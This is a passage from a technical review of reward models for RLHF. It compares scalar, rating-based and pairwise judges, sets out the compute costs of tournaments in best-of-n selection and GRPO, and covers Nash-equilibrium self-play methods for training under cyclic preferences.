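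The benchmarks also don't measure how strong preferences are. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 2 and 1, the Bradley–Terry fit is already 100% accurate, so a cyclic term that corrected the strengths wouldn't improve its accuracy. To detect this benefit, a benchmark would need to record what share of people chose each response and test the predicted probabilities against those shares.

If cycles can't explain the gains, the gains must come from another difference, such as the larger output, the constraint on embedding length, the gate computed from the prompt, or the training settings. Zhang and colleagues tested GPM without the gate, without the length constraint, and without both. With one plane, neither the gate nor the constraint can change the sign of a score, so they can affect accuracy only by changing what the network learns.

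On the 2B model, the one-plane GPM scored 80.33 with both the length constraint and the gate, 81.80 without the length constraint, 80.39 without the gate and 80.98 without either. These features therefore can't explain its lead over the original baseline, which scored 74.85. The 8B results are less consistent. With three or four planes, removing either feature eliminated most or all of GPM's lead. With one or two planes, removing only the length constraint did the same, but removing both features made almost no difference.

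### Ratings, comparisons and joint reading on matched data

HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) compares reward models trained on attribute ratings with Bradley–Terry models trained on pairwise comparisons. Annotators rated and compared the same responses, so each method had labels designed for it. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training labels and method | Output | RewardBench |
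|---|---|---|
| Ratings of five attributes | Five scores | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | One score | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry | One score | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled Bradley–Terry | One score | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then scaled Bradley–Terry | One score | 93.7 |
| Comparisons, joint-input model | Verdict only | 90.0 |
| Comparisons, joint-input model | Justification and verdict | 88.1 |

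The scaled version uses the strength of each preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

A pair with a clear winner therefore counts three times as much as a close one. Wang and colleagues also tried subtracting m from the reward difference inside σ, which trains the model to separate the two rewards more when the preference is strong. This did no better overall than the plain loss.

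The model with five scores beat plain Bradley–Terry by 0.9 points. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings did even better with a single score, so the advantage seems to come from the ratings, not from having more outputs. Bradley–Terry slightly outscored the five-attribute model once its loss also used the strength of preferences. Using both ratings and preferences worked best. The model in the table reached 93.7, and extrapolating its weights further in the direction of training raised this to 94.1.

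The models also have different strengths, which the averages don't show. The five-attribute model scored higher than plain Bradley–Terry on hard chat questions (85.5 vs. 80.3) but lower on reasoning (95.1 vs. 97.9). As in the tests of GPM and HRC, each method has only one score, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

A less controlled comparison shows a larger gap. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts a distribution of scores for each attribute and combines the distributions with a gate like ArmoRM's. With Llama-3 8B, the resulting model scored 91.2 on RewardBench, while a Bradley–Terry model scored 83.6. However, ArmoRM scored 90.8 with a single score per attribute, so predicting distributions may have added only 0.4 points. Most of the gap could come from the attribute ratings, which ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't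 use.

The joint-input models in Wang and colleagues' table were less accurate than the scalar ones, although they learned from the same comparisons. The verdict-only model scored 1.5 points below plain Bradley–Terry. Learning to write the annotators' justifications before the verdict lowered the score by another 1.9 points, and accuracy on reasoning fell from 90.9 to 84.9. Training on each pair in both orders helped the justification model, which scored 86.8 without it.

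These results don't show that writing out reasoning is harmful in general. The model learned to imitate short human explanations. RRM, which learned its reasoning through reinforcement learning, outperformed a version that gave verdicts directly. The controlled 2025 test of PairJudge RM favored reading two solutions together, but it covered only math problems, and its design may have helped the pair model. The evidence for joint reading is therefore stronger for problems with checkable answers than for preferences in general.

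### Whether higher accuracy produces a better policy

Malik found that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results. This is expected, because the benchmark also involves picking the best response, from a set of four. For proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, Malik claims only that the benchmark provides a helpful signal. Results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different families of language model, so a developer can't just choose the reward model with the highest score.

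The original RewardBench may be an even less reliable guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models of the time, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies. This weakens the case for GPM in particular, because its lead over Bradley–Terry is clearer on RewardBench than on RewardBench 2.

In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, too, a more accurate reward model did not always train a better policy. Their 8B Bradley–Terry model scored 14 points higher on RewardBench 2 than their 2B one, but the Llama policies trained with them had almost equal length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, at 40.6% and 40.1%. This rate is the share of comparisons the policy won, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. With HRC, the less accurate 2B model produced the better policy, even though the 2B model and the policy came from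 different model families.

The connection is weak partly because a benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, here mostly from 20 other language models. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy's responses to increase reward, and may produce types of answer that the reward model overrates but the benchmark doesn't contain. Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which affects training. Two reward models with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different policies, so a one-point lead on either benchmark is a weak reason to choose one output form over another.

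## What joint comparison costs in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning

When a joint-input model compares every pair among 64 responses, it processes about 47 times as much text as a scalar model. A tournament reduces this to about 1.5 times, but the result may then depend on which responses are paired.

### Counting tokens

Suppose the prompt and each of the 64 responses are 500 tokens long. A scalar or embedding model needs 64 passes of 1,000 tokens. An embedding model such as GPM or HRC must also combine the embeddings. With three planes, each pairwise score takes nine multiplications, so all 2,016 pairs take about 18,000, compared with about 8 billion for a network with 8 billion parameters to process a single token. The developer can often skip the pairwise scores, because a response's average score against a group can be computed from its own embedding and the group's mean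 embedding.

A joint-input model processes the prompt and two responses, 1,500 tokens in all, for every comparison. In the table, a round is a set of passes that can run simultaneously if there are enough machines.

| Method | Passes | Tokens | Tokens with the prompt cached | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar or embedding model | 64 | 64,000 | 32,500 | 1 |
| Joint-input, all pairs | 2,016 | 3,024,000 | 2,016,500 | 1 |
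| Joint-input, all pairs in both orders | 4,032 | 6,048,000 | 4,032,500 | 1 |
| Joint-input, knockout | 63 | 94,500 | 63,500 | 6 |
| Joint-input, knockout in both orders | 126 | 189,000 | 126,500 | 6 |
| Joint-input, sequential sweep | 63 | 94,500 | 63,500 | 63 |
| Joint-input, four random opponents each | 256 | 384,000 | 256,500 | 1 |
| Joint-input, fixed reference | 64 | 96,000 | 64,500 | 1 |

A decoder's internal state for the prompt doesn't depend on the responses that follow, so the developer can compute it once and reuse it. This halves the scalar model's work but reduces the joint-input model's by only a third, so the ratio between them rises to about 62. A joint-input decoder can also reuse its state for the first response, since the comparisons of A with B and of A with C both begin with the prompt followed by A. Comparing all pairs in one order would then take only about 1.04 million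 tokens. An encoder such as PairRM can't reuse either state, because its tokens also attend to later ones.

Comparisons take longer when the judge writes out its reasoning, because a network can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time. If a judge writes 1,000 tokens per comparison, a knockout among 64 responses generates 63,000 tokens, about twice as many as the responses contain, and comparing all pairs generates 2 million. A judge that reasons about each response separately would generate 64,000 tokens, slightly more than the knockout. Joint comparison therefore takes more compute than an ordinary scalar model, but not necessarily more than a scorer that also reasons.

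### Avoiding most of the comparisons

In a sequential sweep, the developer keeps the best response so far and compares it with the next one. For 64 responses, this takes 63 comparisons, and each has to wait for the one before. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) describes earlier work by Qin and colleagues that repeats such sweeps a fixed number of times. Qin and colleagues also used heapsort, a sorting algorithm that produces a full ranking and needs on the order of n log n comparisons, or roughly 400 for 64 responses.

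A knockout pairs the responses at random, drops the losers, and pairs the winners again. Each comparison eliminates one response, so a knockout also takes 63 comparisons. But the 32 comparisons in the first round can run at the same time, followed by rounds of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Comparing all pairs would be faster still with enough machines, since no comparison has to wait for another, but it would take 32 times the compute.

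In a partial round-robin, each response meets a few random opponents. The developer can rank the responses by the share of comparisons they win, or fit Elo ratings, which also account for the opponents' strength. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried a partial round-robin with 16 candidate answers in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*. Accuracy leveled off at about four or five opponents per candidate, close to the accuracy with all 15.

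The developer can also compare every response with the same fixed reference. With both the prompt and the reference cached, this takes about 33,000 tokens, almost as few as a scalar model needs. But it turns the joint-input model into a scalar reward, because each response gets one number, its preference score against the reference. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then C comes first with A as the reference, and A comes first with B as the reference. The method can also fail to select a response that beats all the others. In the earlier example, where D beats A and B by 0.1 each and A beats B by 3, using B as the reference puts A far ahead of D.

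### What a cycle does to a tournament

If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a knockout is won by whichever response skips the first round, so the bracket alone decides the result. For example, if A and B meet first, A wins and then loses to C. In a sequential sweep, the last response wins. A full round-robin would give each response one win and reveal the tie.

A chain of wins still leads from a knockout winner to every rival. Each eliminated response lost to another response, which either won the tournament or lost in a later round, so following the losses forward always leads to the winner. If E loses to each of A, B and C, no chain of wins leads from E to any of them, so E can't win under any bracket. More generally, if every member of a group beats every response outside it, the winner must come from that group. In particular, a response that beats all the others always wins.

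Winning a knockout tournament doesn't mean that a response would beat most of the others. The winner among 64 responses is compared with only six of them, and it could lose to all of the other 57.

Errors in the verdicts weaken these guarantees. Suppose D is better than the other 63 responses, but the judge picks D only 90% of the time in each comparison. D has to win six matches in a row to win the knockout, so its chance is 0.9⁶, or 53%. A sequential sweep also uses 63 comparisons, but D's chance of winning is only about 14% when averaged over random positions, because D has to survive 63 comparisons if it comes first and only one if it comes last. In the knockout, taking the majority of three independent verdicts per match raises D's chance to 84% but requires 189 comparisons. This wouldn't help if the judge made the same mistake every time, as it might if it favored whichever response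 it was shown first.

### How many comparisons are enough

Chen, Pan and colleagues study a knockout tournament in which a language model writes N candidate solutions and compares the two solutions in each match K times, with the majority deciding the winner. Writing the candidates takes N calls to the model and the matches take K(N − 1), so the total is less than (K + 1)N. With 64 candidates and four comparisons per match, the total is 316 calls, just under the bound of 320.

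Their guarantee rests on two assumptions about the problem. The model must write a correct solution with probability at least $p_{\text{gen}}$, which can be small but not zero. Given any correct solution and any incorrect one, it must also pick the correct one with probability at least $p_{\text{comp}}$, which must be above one half. Then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-p_{\text{gen}})^N + \lceil \log_2 N \rceil\, e^{-2K(p_{\text{comp}}-0.5)^2}.$$

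The first term is an upper bound on the chance that no candidate is correct. The second is an upper bound on the chance that an incorrect solution knocks out a correct one on the way to the final, and this bound grows with the number of rounds.

With $p_{\text{gen}}$ at 0.1, $p_{\text{comp}}$ at 0.75 and 64 candidates, the first term of the bound is 0.001. The second term is 3.6 with four comparisons per match, which guarantees nothing. It falls to 0.002 with 64 comparisons per match, but the knockout then takes 4,032 comparisons, as many as comparing all pairs in both orders. The bound is therefore too loose to show that a knockout needs few comparisons.

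A direct calculation is more encouraging. Let p be the share of correct solutions at the start of a round, and q the chance that a correct solution beats an incorrect one. The winner of a match is correct if both solutions are correct, or if one is correct and the judge picks it:

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,q.$$

If p = 0.1 and q = 0.75, six rounds with one comparison per match raise the chance that the final winner is correct to 64%. Four comparisons per match raise it to 86%. Chen and colleagues also prove that with K fixed, the chance of failure falls toward zero as the number of candidates grows.

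Cycles do no harm under these assumptions because every correct solution usually beats every incorrect one, so a cycle can form only among correct solutions or only among incorrect ones. The assumptions fail if the judge consistently prefers some incorrect solution to a correct one, and repeating the comparison then makes the mistake more certain. For such cases, Chen and colleagues propose a league that ranks solutions by their average win rate and takes NK comparisons. It requires some correct solutions to have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, though they can lose to particular opponents. In their experiments, the league and the knockout were about equally accurate.

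They tested the knockout on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 together generating and comparing the candidate answers. Accuracy rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. Majority voting picks the most common final answer and needs no judge, but with 64 candidates it was less accurate than the knockout with eight, which takes at most 40 calls. On problems where the models' comparisons were right more than half the time, the knockout's accuracy rose from 55% to 80%.

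### Best-of-n results

For best-of-n selection, PairJudge RM uses a version of the knockout designed for math problems. Liu and colleagues group the solutions by final answer and pair only solutions with different answers. If the judge marks both solutions correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both incorrect, both drop out. The tournament ends once all the remaining solutions have the same answer. It takes at most n − 1 comparisons, and none if every solution gives the same answer from the start.

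The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three language models and over 16, 32 and 64 candidates.

| Selection method | MATH-500 | Olympiad Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Best model that scores solutions separately | 66.3 | 30.0 |
| Majority voting | 69.4 | 32.8 |
| PairJudge RM with knockout | 73.0 | 33.9 |

PairJudge RM beats separate scoring by a large margin, but majority voting also beats all the separate scorers and needs no computation beyond generating the solutions. PairJudge RM leads majority voting by 3.6 points on MATH-500 and by only 1.1 on the harder problems. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main limitation is the time needed for several rounds of comparison, which may rule it out where users expect a quick answer.

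The effect of joint reading is clearer in PairJudge RM's controlled comparison with a critic that reasons about one solution at a time. Both judges write out their reasoning, and 64 separate judgments take about as much compute as 63 comparisons. With 64 candidates, the pair model solved 79.2% of the MATH-500 problems. The critic solved 78.6% when it discarded solutions it judged incorrect and took a majority vote among the rest, and 76.4% when it picked the solution it rated most likely to be correct. The pair model's lead over the majority vote is only three problems out of 500, so most of its advantage over ordinary scalar models may come from reasoning.

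The gains in *Reward Reasoning Model* are much larger. Given 32 candidates per question, RRM-32B selected a correct answer 77.4% of the time on average across tests of general knowledge, mathematics and science, compared with 55.8% for a scalar Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. The gap was widest in mathematics, at 89.8% against 56.3%. RRM needed 31 comparisons per question, each with a long chain of thought. Sampling five verdicts for each pair raised the average to 79.7% but took 155 comparisons. These results again combine the effects of joint reading and reasoning.

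A second test in the same paper shows that a knockout can lose very little accuracy compared with Elo ratings. With eight candidate solutions per math problem, RRM-32B reached 90.0% with a knockout of seven comparisons and 90.3% with Elo ratings, which take 28 comparisons if every pair is compared. The 7B model reached 88.2% and 88.5%. Repeating each knockout comparison eight times and taking the majority helped slightly more than using Elo ratings, raising accuracy to 90.4% for the 32B model and 88.7% for the 7B model.

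Scoring responses separately can also work better than comparing them. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 competition problems, and human experts graded them from 0 to 7. The paper's ProofGrader runs o3 five times on each proof, with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median grade. The proofs it selected had an average human grade of 4.14, close to the 4.62 from perfect selection. ProofGrader did better than both a knockout tournament and a full round-robin that used o3 as the judge.

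Ma and colleagues say that pairwise selection takes much more computation, but this is true only of the round-robin. For 16 proofs, ProofGrader takes 80 calls, the round-robin 120 and the knockout 15. The marking scheme explains much of ProofGrader's success, since an o3 grader with neither a marking scheme nor a reference solution selected clearly worse proofs. The result is therefore strong evidence for giving a judge detailed criteria, but it is evidence against joint comparison only if the pairwise judges had the same criteria.

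Sandan and colleagues used knockout tournaments to grade answers rather than to select one. In each match, the judge scores both answers, and an answer's final grade is its average score over all its matches. Across three Llama judges and tests on university exams and translations, the average correlation with experts' grades was 0.441, compared with 0.405 when the judges graded each answer separately. Judging each pair in both orders doubled the compute and raised the correlation to 0.475. On translations, however, the largest judge did better with separate grading, which had a correlation of 0.397, compared with 0.268 for the knockout. Sandan and colleagues suggest that a strong model can judge a translation without comparing it to another, so showing it a second translation only adds noise.

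### Comparing responses during reinforcement learning

Best-of-n selection needs only a winner, but GRPO needs a reward for every response in the group at every training step. For a group of eight, a scalar or embedding model needs eight passes. A joint-input model needs 28 to compare every pair, or 56 to compare every pair in both orders. If the prompt and each response are 500 tokens long, scoring the responses separately takes 8,000 tokens, comparing every pair takes 42,000, and comparing every pair in both orders takes 84,000.

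The simplest way to turn comparisons into rewards is to use each response's win rate against the rest of the group. Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method for training image generators, does this. In a three-way cycle, every response wins half its comparisons, so the group provides no reward signal.

*Reward Reasoning Model* uses Elo ratings as the reward instead. Each of the eight responses is compared with four others chosen at random, which gives 32 comparisons. There are only 28 distinct pairs, so a partial round-robin saves no comparisons in such a small group. The judge was RRM-32B, and the policy had 7 billion parameters. If each judgment is as long as a response, generating the judgments takes about 18 times as much compute as generating the responses, because there are four judgments per response and the judge is more than four times as large as the policy. The policy's accuracy on science and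 general knowledge questions rose steadily, although the training used no reference answers.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full round-robin with repeated knockout tournaments. A response earns one point for each match it wins. After one knockout among eight responses, the winner has 3 points, the runner-up 2, the losing semifinalists 1 each, and the other four none. Leaving out a separate reward for correct formatting, GRPO turns these points into advantages of 2.02, 1.07, 0.12, 0.12 and four times −0.83. The policy therefore gets a strong signal from the winner but no information about how the bottom four differ.

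The draw also affects the rewards. The second-best response has a one in seven chance of meeting the best one in the first round and earning nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffle the responses, rerun the tournament, and add up the points. If some responses form a cycle, a single tournament rewards whichever member gets the luckiest draw, and repeating it averages out some of this luck.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports using web search, and a 72B model from the same family judged the reports against written criteria. The table shows the results on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for such reports, after one and two passes through the training data. The training times are for the first pass.

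| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training time (hours) | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 88.59 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.65 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.91 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.77 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.05 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the result for three tournaments, which took 25% fewer calls and 23.5% less time than comparing all pairs and scored 6.03 points higher. But by the end of the second pass, three tournaments scored 2.76 points lower than all pairs. Adding a fourth tournament lowered the score by 6 points at the first checkpoint and raised it by 7 at the second. Each row of results comes from a single training run, so with swings this large, a 6-point lead could be partly luck.

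Tournaments had a smaller advantage in other tests. The judge that provided the rewards also graded the reports, so Yang and colleagues had a different model regrade the policies from the first checkpoint. All four tournament versions still beat all pairs, though the three-tournament version's lead shrank from 6.03 points to 3.21. On a benchmark of medical questions, the three-tournament version scored 51.56 and all pairs scored 51.69. The evidence that tournaments can match all pairs with fewer comparisons is therefore stronger than the evidence that they produce a better policy.

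The number of calls also explains little of the training time. Four tournaments and all pairs both take 28 calls, but their times differ by more than 15 hours. Methods that scored each report separately took 11.48 hours on average, while one tournament, with seven calls, took 59.65 hours. Perhaps the rewards led the policies to write reports of different lengths or search the web more often, which would affect training time regardless of how much compute the judge used.

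Separate scoring produced worse policies at first, with an average score of 38.98 across five methods. However, one of them, a GRPO variant for multiple rewards called GDPO, reached 50.71 after the second pass, slightly higher than comparing all pairs. Yang and colleagues list eight calls per prompt for separate scoring, but that count applies only to methods that give each report one overall score. Some of the methods judged each of the five to seven criteria in a separate call, which takes 40 to 56 calls per prompt, more than comparing all pairs.

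The number of calls can also be a misleading measure of computation when the judge reads more than two responses at once. In another version of Tournament-GRPO, the judge picks the best two of four reports, so one tournament takes only three calls. Eight such tournaments, or 24 calls per prompt, gave the highest score after the second pass, 55.09. If the prompt and each response were 500 tokens long, the judge would process 60,000 tokens in those 24 calls, compared with 42,000 for all 28 pairs.

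### Paying for the comparisons once

A developer can avoid running a joint-input judge during training by having it label a fixed dataset beforehand. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, RRM-32B labeled pairs of responses to 80,000 prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B then learned from the labels by direct preference optimization. Its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult instructions, rose from 18.3 to 55.4. Labels from RRM-7B gave 53.8 and labels from GPT-4o gave 51.9. Comparing all pairs in groups of eight responses would take 80,000 comparisons for fewer than 3,000 prompts. But the fixed labels cover only responses written before training, so the judge can't correct new mistakes the policy learns to make.

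The same labels could train a reward model that takes less compute to run and scores each new response in one pass. Skywork AI did something similar for its scalar models. An embedding model trained this way could also preserve any cycles in the judge's preferences, with almost the same compute at run time as a scalar model.

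## Training a policy when no response beats all others

When people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no best response for a developer to train a policy to give. How the policy should respond then depends on which opponent it has to beat.

### Fixed and adaptive opponents

Suppose each preference in the loop has a probability of 2/3, and the opponent is a fixed policy that answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. A's average win rate against this opponent is

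$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.517.$$

The same calculation gives 0.450 for B and 0.533 for C. These are scalar rewards, so the KL objective and GRPO can use them directly, and a policy that only maximizes them always answers C. But the best response depends on the choice of opponent, and against one that always answers C, it is B.

Munos and colleagues let the opponent adapt. They look for the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible:

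$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

The solution is a Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. Against this policy, each response beats one of the three, loses to another and ties with itself, so its average win rate is one half.

Munos and colleagues argue that this target also reflects disagreement between people better than a scalar reward does. In a version of their example, 30% of people prefer A to B, 35% prefer B to C, and 35% prefer C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these preferences gives B a slightly higher reward than A or C, so a policy that maximizes reward always answers B. If the first group grew to just over a third, the policy would switch to always answering A. The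 Nash policy answers A and B 35% of the time each and C 30%, and these shares change smoothly with the size of the groups.

However, a Nash policy doesn't protect minorities in general. When one response beats every other, the policy always gives that response. In the earlier example of five labelers, it always answers A, which three of them like best and the other two rank last.

The Nash target can also differ from reward maximization when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy's responses always have a reward of 1, while another's have a reward of 10 on 20% of occasions and 0 on the rest. The second policy has a higher average reward, 2, but loses 58% of its comparisons with the first. This difference matters when a KL penalty prevents the policy from giving the best response every time.

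### Why self-play can go in circles

Both players in this game have the same choices and the same goal, so a developer can train one policy against itself. SPO, by Swamy and colleagues, and SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, are two self-play methods from 2024. As Huang and colleagues describe it, each round of SPPO aims for the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)},$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is response y's average win rate against the current policy and η sets the size of the step. In practice, the policy writes K responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each one beats the group. Training then pushes $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_t(y))$ toward η times the estimated win rate minus one half, so responses that win more than half the time become more likely.

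The table shows the results of applying this update to the loop with η = 6, starting from the opponent's shares in the first example. The last column gives the highest win rate that any single response achieves against the policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Best response's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 53.3% (C) |
| After round 1 | 54% | 22% | 24% | 55.4% (C) |
| After round 5 | 18% | 16% | 66% | 58.1% (B) |
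| After round 10 | 10% | 80% | 9% | 61.9% (A) |
| After round 16 | 90% | 3% | 7% | 64.4% (C) |
| Average of all 17 policies | 39% | 35% | 26% | 51.4% (A) |

The policy chases whatever beats its current favorite, and it gets easier to beat as it goes round. Taking smaller steps would slow this drift but not stop it. To see why, take the logarithm of the update and average it over the three responses:

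$$\tfrac{1}{3}\sum_y \log \pi_{t+1}(y) = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_y \log \pi_t(y) + \tfrac{\eta}{2} - \log Z_t, \qquad Z_t = \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

The policy wins half its comparisons with itself, and the exponential function is convex, so $Z_t$ is at least $e^{\eta/2}$. The average log-probability of the three responses therefore falls in every round unless all three have the same win rate. This average is highest at the Nash policy, which gives the responses equal probability, so the policy keeps moving away from the Nash policy.

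The average of the policies behaves much better. If a response y kept beating the policies, its probability would keep growing, but it can't exceed one. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives the bound

$$P(y \succ \bar{\pi}_T) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \frac{\log\big(1/\pi_0(y)\big)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8},$$

where $\bar{\pi}_T$ is the average policy and $\pi_0$ the starting one. With a suitable η, the right side shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

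This guarantee is weak for language models because any particular response is very unlikely under the initial policy. If y has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, log(1/π₀(y)) is 347. The bound then guarantees that y beats the average policy at most 60% of the time only after about 17,000 rounds. The experiments with GPM and HRC ran for three rounds.

The average is also awkward to deploy, because it requires picking one of the saved policies at random for each prompt and letting it write the whole response. Storing 17 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 272 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Averaging the networks' parameters leaves only one model to store, but it doesn't average their output probabilities. Munos and colleagues use a moving average of the parameters as an approximation in one of their algorithms, Nash-EMA. A developer could also train a new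 model to imitate responses from all the saved policies, but this requires another training run.

### Getting the last policy to settle

In Nash-MD, the main algorithm from Munos and colleagues, the policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy:

$$\pi'_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}.$$

If the current policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the reference answers each a third of the time, and α is 0.5, the opponent answers A 58.6% of the time and B and C 20.7% each. The opponent is less extreme than the policy, and computing it requires only the current and reference models. When every response has its own adjustable probability, the last policy provably converges to the Nash policy of a game with a KL penalty for departing from the reference. A real language model can't adjust each response separately, so the proof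 doesn't strictly apply to it.

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024), or INPO, keeps the current policy as the opponent and puts the KL penalty into the objective. This leads to the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\alpha}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}\, e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

The pull toward the reference can stop the policy from drifting outward. In the loop with η = 6 and an equal mixture as the reference, each round multiplies a small deviation from the equal mixture by $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2 + 1/3}$. The deviation grows by 15% a round without the pull (α = 0) but shrinks by 9% with α = 0.3. The INPO paper proves that the last policy converges at a rate of O(1/T), so there is no need to mix old policies. But if the reference isn't a Nash policy itself, the pull also changes the policy that training converges to, which becomes a compromise between winning and staying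 close to the reference.

Another remedy is an extragradient method, which takes a trial step, measures how each response does against the trial policy, and then uses those win rates to update the original policy. If three responses start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the ordinary update moves them to 54%, 22% and 24%, which is farther from the equal mixture. The extragradient update moves them to 50%, 22% and 28%, which is slightly closer. Raheja and Pochhi report that EGPO uses extragradient steps to make the last policy converge. The disadvantage is that each round needs a second set of comparisons.

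Strong enough regularization can make even a simple algorithm converge. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), earlier methods either guarantee convergence only for the average policy or add a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The paper proves that the last policy converges quickly without that penalty if a certain norm of the preference function is below 1. In the loop, for example, suppose each round finds the best policy against the previous one, with a KL penalty of coefficient β for moving away from a fixed equal-mixture reference. A small deviation is then multiplied by about 0.096/β each round, so it roughly halves when β is 0.2 but nearly doubles when β is 0.05.

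A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and compute a Nash policy when a user asks a question. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples N responses from the reference policy, collects the preferences between them, and finds a Nash mixture by linear programming, which takes time on the order of $N^{3.5}$ once the preferences are known. The paper's alternative, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with a series of simple updates that use a look-ahead step. Averaging over rounds is easy here because a policy is a list of N probabilities. But the comparisons add computation to every answer, unless the preference model uses embeddings.

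### How GPO gets back to one number per response

Zhang and colleagues adapt SPPO to GPM in General Preference Optimization (GPO), which uses average preference scores instead of average win rates. Response i's average score against K samples is

$$\hat{s}_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (R D v_i)\cdot(D v_k) = (R D v_i)\cdot\Big(D\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\Big) = (R D v_i)\cdot(D\bar{v}).$$

The score is linear in the opponent's embedding, so a response's average score against the samples equals its score against their mean embedding $\bar v$. GPO therefore needs only $\bar v$ to give each response a single number, as a scalar reward model would. GPO trains the policy to change each response's log-probability in proportion to this number.

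In the circle example, A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. If the policy gives these responses 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the mean embedding is (0.25, 0.087). With a weight of 0.8, the average scores are 0.069 for A, −0.208 for B and 0.139 for C, so C again scores highest against this policy. Within a round, these scores rank the responses as any scalar reward would. The cycle appears only between rounds, as changes in the policy move the mean embedding. For the equal mixture, the mean embedding is zero, so every response scores zero and training doesn't change the policy. Umer and colleagues keep GPM's dimensions separate instead of adding them into one number.

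Scores and win rates can rank responses differently. Suppose one response wins 99% of the time against half the samples and 40% against the rest, while another wins 70% of the time against all of them. Their average win rates are 69.5% and 70%, but their average scores are 2.09 and 0.85, so GPO strongly favors the first response and SPPO slightly favors the second. The two methods can also have different equilibria. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time, the Nash policy chooses B 67% of the time when computed from win rates and 73% when computed from scores.

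Zhang and colleagues prove that GPO's average policy converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ if each round finds the exact solution. Their experiments test the policy from each of three rounds instead of the average, so the theorem doesn't cover the policies they evaluate.

### Win rates with GPM

Zhang and colleagues used GPM and Bradley–Terry models with 2 and 8 billion parameters to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both SPPO and GPO. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares the resulting policies' answers with GPT-4-Turbo's and also uses GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The table shows the results after the third round.

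| Preference model and training | Length-controlled win rate: BT | GPM | Raw win rate: BT | GPM | Length in tokens: BT | GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 40.01 | 36.06 | 42.12 | 45.61 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B, GPO | 42.21 | 37.74 | 44.20 | 48.25 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 42.55 | 39.45 | 40.92 | 41.64 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 40.37 | 38.98 | 38.56 | 41.54 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

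Across the three rounds, GPM had a higher raw win rate than Bradley–Terry in all 12 comparisons but a lower length-controlled win rate in 10. Both exceptions were in the first round. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPM again had the higher raw rate in all 12 but the lower length-controlled rate in eight.

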